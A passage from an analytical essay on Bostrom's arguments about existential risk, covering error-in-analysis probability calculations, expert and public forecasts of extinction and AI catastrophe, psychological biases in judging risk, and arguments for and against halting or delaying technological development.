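In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes invention look random. Engineers build on related technologies in steps they can explain, so researchers could map possible technologies and identify many of the dangerous ones before anyone developed them. He compares Bostrom to a driver who thinks a broken-down car can't be fixed because it has thousands of parts, when a mechanic would know where to look. Mapping would work better for dangers that follow from known physics or biology than for unexpected ones, and a good map of dangerous technologies would also help terrorists.

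Ćirković also objects that Bostrom mostly takes the size of the apocalyptic residual as given, and suggests that oppression increases it. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect" after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, but if the effect is real, worldwide surveillance would produce more of the people it was meant to catch.

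### When the calculation may be wrong

Type 0 raises the question of how far to trust an expert's calculation that something is safe. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) introduced the formula that adds the risk from a flawed analysis to the risk the analysis reports, and applied it to particle accelerators.

One of their examples is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. Some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn all the matter it met into more of the same. An influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. To finish the sum one has to assume a chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. With 1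 in 10,000, the result is

0.997 × (2 × 10^-9) + 0.003 × 10^-4 ≈ 3 × 10^-7

That is about 1 in 3.3 million, 150 times the published limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival without allowing for observation selection effects. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out this flaw after the collider had been running for five years. They supplied a different argument that supported the same conclusion, putting the risk below one in a trillion per year.

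Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion equal to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It was equal to 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the scientists got this calculation wrong and not the one about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

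The main test case for Ord and colleagues is the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, which was about to start running when they wrote. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from it, the chance of a disaster that killed all 6.5 billion people alive would have to be below 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume so low a chance without further argument.

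This is the weakest point in their case. A flawed proof that a bridge is safe does not make the bridge likely to fall. Ord and colleagues say that nobody needs to worry about dropping a pencil, because there is no plausible way for that to destroy the world and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. A particle accelerator could conceivably destroy the world, but the dispute is about how probable that is. Their recommendation to use several independent arguments is stronger. The report on black holes at the Geneva collider argued that they would evaporate, that stable ones would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that if they could lose it, cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to be flawed before the danger became serious.

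Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be wrong too. If they would revise a published risk from one in a billion to one in a million, but there were a 90% chance that people should trust the published figure, the risk would still be about one in ten million.

The method supports Bostrom's larger argument mainly by countering claims that a new technology is almost perfectly safe. It can't show that a risk is large, and it lowers very high estimates. For example, if an argument puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 95%, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is 77%.

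### Estimates from 2002 to 2022

No calculation can settle how dangerous future technologies are, so people have offered numerical estimates based on judgment. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion and gave no time frame.

In 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute informally polled people attending its Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median respondent gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5% from superintelligent AI, 5% from nanotechnology weapons and 2% from an engineered pandemic. People who dismissed the subject had little reason to attend, so the sample probably overrepresented those who take these risks seriously.

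The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century. Supporters of Bostrom's view sometimes cite this figure because it came from mainstream economists. But Nicholas Stern's team had not investigated the causes of extinction. They assumed the 0.1% in order to discount benefits to future people, who might never exist.

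In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He puts the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and from all natural risks together at one in ten thousand. These are one person's well-informed judgements, and Ord says they are meant to show the right order of magnitude. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, which changes both the event and the date. Such errors are common and make estimates look easier to compare than they are.

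The most careful attempt to improve on individual opinion was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events in the near future. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall medians. These are the results for 2100, with AI specialists as the experts in the last two rows:

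| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

In the tournament, a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. A permanent world tyranny would count as neither, so the tournament's figures leave out part of existential risk.

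Both groups attributed most of the risk to human activity. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from nuclear weapons at 4%, compared with 0.05% for natural causes other than disease. Their figures for disease fit Bostrom's argument less well, with 1% for natural pathogens and 0.8% for engineered ones. However, these figures are for catastrophe rather than extinction, and a natural disease that killed a tenth of humanity would still be very unlikely to kill everyone.

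Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and short-term events are poor substitutes for long-term ones. Nobody can reward a correct forecast of extinction, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. This encourages people to think, but also to stay close to the expected answer.

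Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that months of discussion hardly changed either side's views, which should have converged if everyone had been weighing the same evidence impartially. They suggest that people looked for evidence confirming what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. Those most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

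The choice of participants may also explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Question wording can matter even more. Members of the public gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When another group answered in odds, after seeing examples such as the chance of dying from lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Answers that differ this much do not reflect a settled belief, though nobody has shown that experts are as easily swayed.

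### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that now have answers. Both groups had underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups had also been too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Across all the questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than simply assuming that nothing would change.

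The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and several had suspected that recent advances were mostly hype, which is some reason to discount their low estimates of the risk from AI. But faster progress does not necessarily mean greater danger, and participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on extinction. No group has yet shown that its long-range estimates deserve special trust.

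Estimates about AI vary more than any others. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very large figures. Before a Harvard event on the subject, attendees answered a nearly identical question and gave a mean of 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced a great deal since the survey, so the difference can't be attributed to either factor alone.

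Individual estimates of the risk from AI vary even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers the risk effectively zero. Many of these people give no time frame, and some mean only extinction while others include any permanent loss of human control. The same person could consistently put extinction at 5% and the broader category at 40%.

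*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, which would be a reason to give more weight to the views of experts who know them. Or people who already worry may be more likely to learn the arguments. A survey conducted at a single time can't show which explanation is correct.

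*The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026, users of the prediction website Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about three percentage points coming from AI. Ord's total is more than three times as high, but he also attributes about 60% of it to AI. This agreement on AI's share is only weak confirmation, because many Metaculus users will have seen Ord's figures.

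The Forecasting Research Institute is asking a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new predictions over three years. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes early results, in which experts expect AI to affect society greatly by 2040 but disagree widely about how fast. The institute revised its account of one question after readers noticed that the institute had asked panellists to predict the panel's later verdict but treated their answers as probabilities of the event itself. Repeated surveys will at least show whether people change their minds as AI develops.

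Recent forecasts about engineered pathogens mostly concern events far smaller than extinction. In 2025 the same institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity how likely a human-caused epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. These estimates are of very little help in judging existential risk, because 100,000 deaths is about one person in 80,000, and the estimates don't cover how many such epidemics, if any, could go on to kill everyone else.

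## Whether technological risks are underrated

Bostrom argues that people underrate existential risk, both by thinking a catastrophe less likely than it is and by spending too little on prevention even when they judge the probability correctly. He also argues that they give asteroids and volcanoes more attention than their small share of the risk warrants. These three claims need different evidence.

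To show that people underestimate the probability, one has to know both what they believe and what estimate would be justified, and experts disagree widely about the justified estimate. Whether governments spend too little depends on what more money could achieve and how much future generations count. The complaint about natural hazards is easier to check, because most forecasts rate human-made risks as much more likely than natural ones.

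### What people say the chances are

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed ordinary people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15%. The American figure is close to the experts' 6% in the 2022 forecasting tournament and well above the superforecasters' 1%. Judged against those forecasts, the public doesn't underrate the probability. But most people may have no settled estimate, since their answers vary widely with the wording of the question.

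Polls about AI have the same problem. Android Central reported an October 2025 survey under a headline saying that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, but 61% of respondents also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The two beliefs are in tension, though they don't strictly conflict, since AI could help destroy humanity without being more intelligent than people.

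There is better evidence that people give extinction a low priority. In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, a group that had to rank eight issues put extinction sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, although 63% of Americans in another group agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. The median American thought extinction would need a 30% chance of happening this century to deserve first place, and the median Chinese respondent said 40%.

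The Americans also guessed that the world already spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks, and they wanted it to spend 11%. Two per cent is more than $2 trillion a year, which is not far below global military spending and far above any plausible estimate of what is spent on these risks. People who believe so much is already spent on the problem have less reason to rank it as the top priority.

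The gap between belief and priority also appears in a poll of 3,008 American voters from mid-2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters held this belief but didn't name AI, so only about 2% did both. Voters who held the belief were therefore hardly more likely than the rest to name AI as a top issue (roughly 7% against 5%).

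Putting healthcare first may be reasonable even for someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely. Governments know how to build hospitals, but that person may doubt that anyone knows how to prevent extinction. In Coleman and colleagues' American sample, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but they may not have thought more money would help much.

### Numbers too large to feel

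In 2013 Bostrom blamed part of the neglect of existential risk on scope insensitivity, the tendency for concern to grow much more slowly than the number of victims. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, who thinks extinction triggers "a different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. That attitude is uncommon. Fewer than 10% of people in each of Coleman and colleagues' surveys thought extinction would be good.

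Ordinary scope insensitivity is easier to demonstrate. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues asked one group how likely a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before reducing it became society's top priority. The group then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone on Earth. A control group answered only the question about the Earth. Thinking about the city first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%.

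That threshold is still far too high for anyone who judges risks by expected deaths. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so the threshold for extinction should be 8,000 times lower than the one for the city. Even someone who would put the city first only if disaster there were certain should act on a 0.0125% chance of extinction.

Lowering the threshold did not change how people then divided resources between preventing extinction and five everyday issues. In another experiment, with 568 people, a 10-to-15-minute lesson in expected value did no better. The threshold barely changed, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% among people who took the lesson, compared with 12% among those who didn't. Coleman and colleagues suspect that people's priorities are fairly fixed. Yet on a scale from −3 (everyday issues) to +3 (preventing extinction), the control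 group averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. The way researchers ask may therefore matter a good deal.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about how people compare catastrophes. They described a world with no catastrophe, one in which 80% of people die and one in which everyone dies. They then asked whether the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no deaths to 80%. Other groups got altered versions of the question. These are the shares who thought the last step was worse, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order:

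| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder about the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity reaches a utopia if it survives | 77% | 67% |

The versions about zebras and infertility were meant to make the immediate suffering less prominent. The reminder matters more for Bostrom's case because it was mainly about the long future humanity could have if it survived. Its effect is fair evidence that people overlook the future unless prompted to consider it. It doesn't show that they are wrong to give the future little weight, and even after the reminder, many people still thought the first 80% of deaths mattered more than the last 20%.

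### Good stories and missing precedents

In 2002 Bostrom suggested that people find future dangers more plausible when they are familiar from fiction. A film in which heroes beat an army of robots is more fun to watch than one in which everybody dies without warning, so studios seldom make the second kind, and sudden extinction comes to seem far-fetched. He called this good-story bias and argued that people who suspect they have it should consider boring disasters more likely and exciting ones less likely.

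Bostrom offered no experiment to support his claim that technology's dangers are underrated, and he called the evidence on how people estimate risks in general "ambiguous". About three quarters of motorists thought they were safer than the typical driver, and almost half of the sociologists in one survey expected to become one of the top ten in their field. But one study found that the public overestimates many everyday risks to its own health, and another found the public's estimates consistent with rational judgement. Bostrom also thought some of the driving studies were flawed, because three quarters of drivers can really be better than average if the rest are bad enough. He warned that even firm evidence about personal risks might not apply to the risk of extinction.

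Good-story bias may also be a reason to doubt Bostrom's own scenarios. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* says that Bostrom's book on superintelligence and a book by the physicist Max Tegmark contain "wonderful stories", but adds that a danger is not the greatest one merely because it is easy to talk about.

In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a rough test of which dangers come to mind, 1,128 American adults chose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), an asteroid (22%), robots or AI (16%) and a volcano or tsunami (15%). Many people evidently agree with Bostrom that humanity is a danger to itself. But more respondents chose an asteroid than AI, while Ord thinks AI is about a thousand times more likely than all natural hazards together to cause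 an existential catastrophe.

Precedent may explain that ordering better than films do, since there are plenty of films about murderous machines. Most people have heard of Hiroshima and know what happened to the dinosaurs. In his FAQ, Bostrom says that existential catastrophe seems silly partly because none has ever happened, and impersonal because it has no identifiable victims like the injured children in a charity appeal. Schubert and colleagues cite research on people's similar tendency to concentrate on risks with memorable examples and neglect new ones.

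### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument, if it works, shows that nearly everyone underrates the danger. Bostrom illustrates it with two hypotheses: that 200 billion humans will ever live, and that 200 trillion will. The example starts by treating them as equally likely. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so a person alive today is roughly the 100 billionth human born.

The argument then assumes that people should reason as if they were random samples from everyone who will ever live. The chance of drawing any particular place in the order is one in 200 billion if the total is small and one in 200 trillion if it is large. The odds in favour of the smaller total become

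(1/2 ÷ 1/2) × (1/200 billion ÷ 1/200 trillion) = 1,000 to 1

Someone who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the larger total would end up undecided. But even the smaller total allows for another 100 billion births, which would take nearly 800 years at the present rate of about 130 million a year. The argument is therefore compatible with a low risk this century.

Bostrom does not rely on the doomsday argument, because he thinks humanity's actual situation doesn't meet some of its conditions. One difficulty is deciding whom to count. If distant descendants are so different that nobody today should reason as if they might have been one of them, the argument can't be used to estimate how many of them there will be. Another reply is that a person has a thousand times as many chances to exist if there are 200 trillion humans in total rather than 200 billion, which exactly cancels the argument's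 shift toward the smaller total, though philosophers still disagree about this reply. The argument also applies to every cause of extinction, so it can't show that people underrate technology's dangers in particular.

Bostrom thought in 2002 that the absence of visible aliens might be a better guide to the risk. If many planets produced civilisations that spread through space, astronomers should have noticed signs of them. At least one step towards such a civilisation must therefore be extremely improbable, and Hanson calls this step the Great Filter. If it lies ahead of us, nearly every civilisation may destroy itself soon after developing advanced technology. If it lies in our past, perhaps at the origin of life or of complex cells, the absence of aliens is no reason for alarm. Biologists can't yet tell which is true, so Bostrom takes only "subtle hints" from the argument. He adds that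 finding independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy.

### A benefit that mostly goes to other people

Governments could judge every probability correctly and still spend too little, because safety from extinction is a public good. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the people now alive, divided equally among them. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so it would receive $4 billion of the benefit and lose money by paying for the programme alone.

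Countries could agree by treaty to share the cost of reducing existential risk, but future generations can't join the agreement. On Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10^16 future lives, people now alive make up less than one in a million of those who would benefit. Bostrom remarks that future people would gladly pay the present generation astronomical sums for a little more safety if they could.

The free-rider problem is less serious for a large, rich country than it sounds. A programme that cut the chance of extinction by one in 10,000 would save, on average, 34,000 of the 340 million people in the United States. American agencies value preventing a death at more than $10 million when they assess regulations, so the programme would be worth over $340 billion to Americans alone. If the government turned it down at a tenth of that price, free-riding would not be a good explanation. More likely,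 officials would doubt that the programme cut the risk by that much.

Researchers have their own reasons to neglect the largest risks. An astronomer can study asteroids by counting craters and using a telescope, and other astronomers will know how to judge the results. Nobody has an equally established method for studying superintelligence or permanent totalitarianism. New money might therefore go to asteroids or, as Bostrom also feared, to disasters that would kill many people without threatening humanity's future.

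### Counting papers and money

Bostrom supported his complaint that existential risk is neglected with a chart in his 2013 paper. The chart compared the number of academic papers on various topics in Scopus, a research database, as of August 2012. He found it striking how little attention existential risk had received compared with subjects he considered less important.

A count of this kind depends heavily on the search terms, since a virologist who works on pandemic influenza may never mention human extinction. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that a great deal of academic work bears on individual risks. The chart is therefore decent evidence that few scholars studied existential risk as a whole, but poor evidence that academics neglected the individual risks.

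National risk registers miss existential risks in a different way. Britain's 2023 register covers only the next few years, and its highest band for deaths starts at about 1,000. A disaster that killed a few thousand people and one that killed everyone would get the same score for deaths.

Ord's best-known example of underspending is the Biological Weapons Convention, whose annual budget of $1.4 million was less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. NASA spent more than $300 million testing whether it could deflect a single small asteroid. Yet Ord estimates that the risk from engineered pandemics is more than 300 times higher than that from all natural hazards combined.

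The comparison is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because the convention's budget pays for a small office, while governments spend billions on vaccines, laboratories and disease monitoring. Money should also go where it reduces risk most, which may not be where the risk is greatest. Astronomers knew how to find large asteroids, for example, but nobody has an equally reliable way to find a secret weapons laboratory. Still, if natural hazards carry as little risk as Ord thinks, asteroid defence would have to be very cost-effective to justify spending more on it than on preventing biological attacks.

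### Whether AI is still neglected

In 2002 Bostrom wrote that some of the gravest threats had "gone almost unrecognized". That is no longer true of AI. In May 2023 leading scientists and company heads signed a statement calling it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Price (2024) notes in *Big bang, low bar* that the question had by then reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023.

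Many Americans are also worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race, but the two polls worded their questions differently, so comparing them doesn't show how much concern has grown. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a better comparison. It found that the share of liberals who are concerned has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

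Societies can be widely concerned about a risk and still spend too little on reducing it. Spending on AI safety is hard to total, because companies do much of the work themselves and the same research can make a system both safer and more useful. The old complaint that hardly anyone takes the danger seriously no longer holds for AI, but people may still give it too little priority.

Bostrom's original complaint probably fits other technologies better. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 41% of Americans were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 84% concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about privacy. YouGov's 2025 survey listed "a pandemic" among the possible causes of extinction without separating natural diseases from engineered ones, so it can't show whether people worry about laboratories. The list also left out a permanent world dictatorship,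 which might kill nobody. Bostrom named this in 2013 among the areas that researchers were likely to neglect.

### The case that people overrate these risks

People have long predicted the end of the world, and it hasn't happened. Bostrom concedes in his FAQ that doomsayers do harm, because they frighten people needlessly and make sensible work on the subject look silly. He also doesn't think that basing a prediction on science solves the problem. He suggests that Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome made overconfident predictions in the early 1970s that were, or seemed to be, based on science.

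Ehrlich, a biologist, warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed far fewer. The Club of Rome's 1972 report is a less clear case. *The Limits to Growth* projected that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if trends continued, and about half of that time remains. Both show that educated people can be badly mistaken about how close disaster is, or at least much too sure, though neither was mainly about extinction.

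These failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who says that the end is certain or gives a date for it, but a weak reason to dismiss a 5% estimate. If people warned of ten independent dangers, and each really had the 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that they predicted, there would still be a 35% chance that none of them did. Warnings can also prevent the disasters they describe. And nobody would be alive to look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record of such predictions was bound to look bad.

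Price, a philosopher, argues that critics of warnings about technology need stronger evidence than the people who give them, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly preparing for one. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at around one in 100 launches. The principle supports investigating a danger even when it seems unlikely, but it doesn't determine how much to spend. Anyone could also exploit the principle by inventing a large enough catastrophe. Price replies that expert estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny, which is true of many of them, though some experts put the risk near zero.

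Other critics object that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Nature* took this view in a 2023 editorial, which also said that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price asks why people can't worry about both kinds of danger.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The participants then rated different dangers.

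Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read the headlines also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. The second experiment gave the critics some support, since ratings of how serious present harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, where every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

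The experiments make it unlikely that reading about extinction pushes other worries out of people's minds. They don't show what happens in a newspaper with limited space or a ministry with a fixed budget. If the ministry hires one more person to study extinction, it may have to do without someone to investigate biased software.

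## The case against halting technology

If most existential risk comes from technology, one obvious remedy is to stop inventing things. In his 2013 FAQ, Bostrom rejects this for five reasons:

1. Some technologies reduce the risks that nature or other technologies create.
2. Never developing advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe.
3. People have aims other than minimising existential risk.
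4. Even a great effort to stop progress would probably fail, and the resulting disruption or conflict could increase the risk.
5. There are cheaper ways to reduce existential risk.

Bostrom argues against a general halt to technology. He thinks it makes sense to stop or delay some particular technologies, such as biological weapons, and that the best overall policy is hard to work out. Some of his reasons are much weaker against a temporary halt than a permanent one.

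### What a permanent halt would lose

A permanent halt to technological development is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because it is a form of permanent stagnation. But he doesn't define existential catastrophes as bad, so classifying a halt as one isn't enough to show that people should avoid it.

His argument therefore also depends on the premise that advanced technology would make the future much better. In the *Atlantic* interview with Andersen (2012), he said that human biology limits how long people live, how well they think and how happy they can be even in good conditions. The world also still has much avoidable poverty and disease. In his 2013 paper, he adds that mature technology would use matter and energy far more efficiently and would reach resources beyond the Earth. A society that never left the planet could last only as long as the Earth stayed habitable.

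The loss from halting technology depends on which of Bostrom's estimates of future lives one accepts. If a halted society of a billion people somehow lasted a billion years, it would contain 10^16 lives, the number he uses in his most cautious argument for preventing extinction. Someone who accepts only that estimate would see no loss in the number of lives, though they might think the lives would be worse. If humanity would otherwise settle space, the loss is enormous, because Bostrom's minimum estimate for biological humans is then 10^32 lives.

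People who accept the larger number should almost never choose a permanent halt. Suppose a halted but perfectly safe future would be worth 1% of what humanity could otherwise achieve, and extinction nothing. Halting would then be better only if carrying on had more than a 99% chance of ending in extinction.

### Why a delay is different

A fifty-year pause would be temporary, unlike permanent stagnation, and Bostrom's own figures suggest that even long delays lose relatively little. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives with every second of delay.

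This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small part of the time available, while an existential catastrophe wastes all of it. If a billion years are at stake, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10 million years

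Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same calculation, a century-long pause would lose one ten-millionth of the future, so it is worthwhile if it reduces existential risk by more than 0.00001 percentage points. On the impersonal view, a long pause therefore loses very little if it improves safety and eventually ends, even though a permanent halt would be terrible.

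A century-long halt to research might become permanent, because institutions strong enough to stop research everywhere for that long might be strong enough to stop it forever. Even a one in a thousand chance of a permanent halt would mean an expected loss ten thousand times as large as the loss from a century's delay.

Delay is also worse on the view that only people now alive count, since almost all of them would be dead after a century. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that this view requires weighing the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and he developed the comparison in his 2026 model of when to build superintelligence.

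People also want technology for ordinary reasons, such as curing disease. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an essay that favours restraint, gives an example of the harm caution can do. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Bostrom can't give such benefits much weight, because if existential risk outweighs nearly every other concern, they can't justify even a small increase in it. They matter much more to people who reject his calculations.

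### A rocket in midair

Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair, which is burning fuel and can't stay where it is. A rocket could stand on the launch pad for a long time before the weather destroyed it, and it could drift in space for a very long time. In midair, its crew could reduce the thrust until it hovered, but it would crash when the fuel ran out. They would do better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity.

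Bostrom thinks people should look for a sustainable trajectory instead of a sustainable state. That means a course of development likely to reach technological maturity safely, even if humanity couldn't stay long at some stages along the way.

The analogy shows why stopping need not be safe, but it assumes much of what is in dispute. A hovering rocket crashes when its fuel runs out, so Bostrom has to show that something similar would happen to a society that stopped developing technology. He also has to assume that the engines won't explode on the way up. He concedes that although engineers can calculate how fast a rocket should burn its fuel, nobody knows how to minimise existential risk. He also concedes that the shortest path to mature technology may not be the best.

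### The risk of waiting and the risk of moving on

Danger builds up while people wait, just as the rocket's fuel runs down. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls this a state risk, as opposed to a step risk, which other writers call a transition risk. Someone who sleeps under a dead tree faces a state risk, because it could fall on any night. Cutting the tree down carries a step risk, faced only once. Waiting a week for a better saw makes the cutting safer but adds seven more nights under the tree.

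Nuclear arsenals are mainly a state risk, since each year brings another chance of war, while building the first superintelligence is mainly a transition risk. Halting invention would avoid the danger from superintelligence but leave nuclear weapons and natural hazards in place. People would then have to live indefinitely with today's weapons and only today's defences, which is the best argument for Bostrom's claim that some technologies make people safer.

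Suppose that existing dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe each year, and that superintelligence would end those dangers but building it now has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Waiting 20 years would add a risk of about 2% from the existing dangers. The wait is worthwhile only if people use it to reduce the risk from building superintelligence to below about 8.2%. If the existing dangers amount to only 0.01% a year, reducing it to below about 9.8% is enough.

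McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and tends to raise it otherwise. Most forecasts that estimate AI risk separately give it a large share of the total, which favours delay. However, the delay also has to make AI safer. McAleese notes that a war, or a build-up of unused computing hardware that allowed sudden progress later, could make AI more dangerous.

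Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models what a delay might achieve. The scenario, based on judgements from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, covers the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. A regulator wants to cap that risk at close to 1% a month but delay development by at most a year, because a longer delay could let a rival take the lead.

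To meet the cap, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. If all the developer's computing power went into safety research, each halving would take about three months, and the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If the research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both the cap and the time limit. One policy that does safety research first and then resumes development leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe at the lowest productivity for which it works. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so these figures mainly show how much the risk depends on what people do during a pause.

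### When faster growth could be safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that speeding up technology in general would usually reduce the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. Its simplest model includes only state risk, where each level of technology has its own yearly danger and people pass through the levels in order. The chance of survival is e^(−total hazard), as for natural extinction, but here the total hazard is the sum, over all levels, of the yearly danger at each level multiplied by the time spent there.

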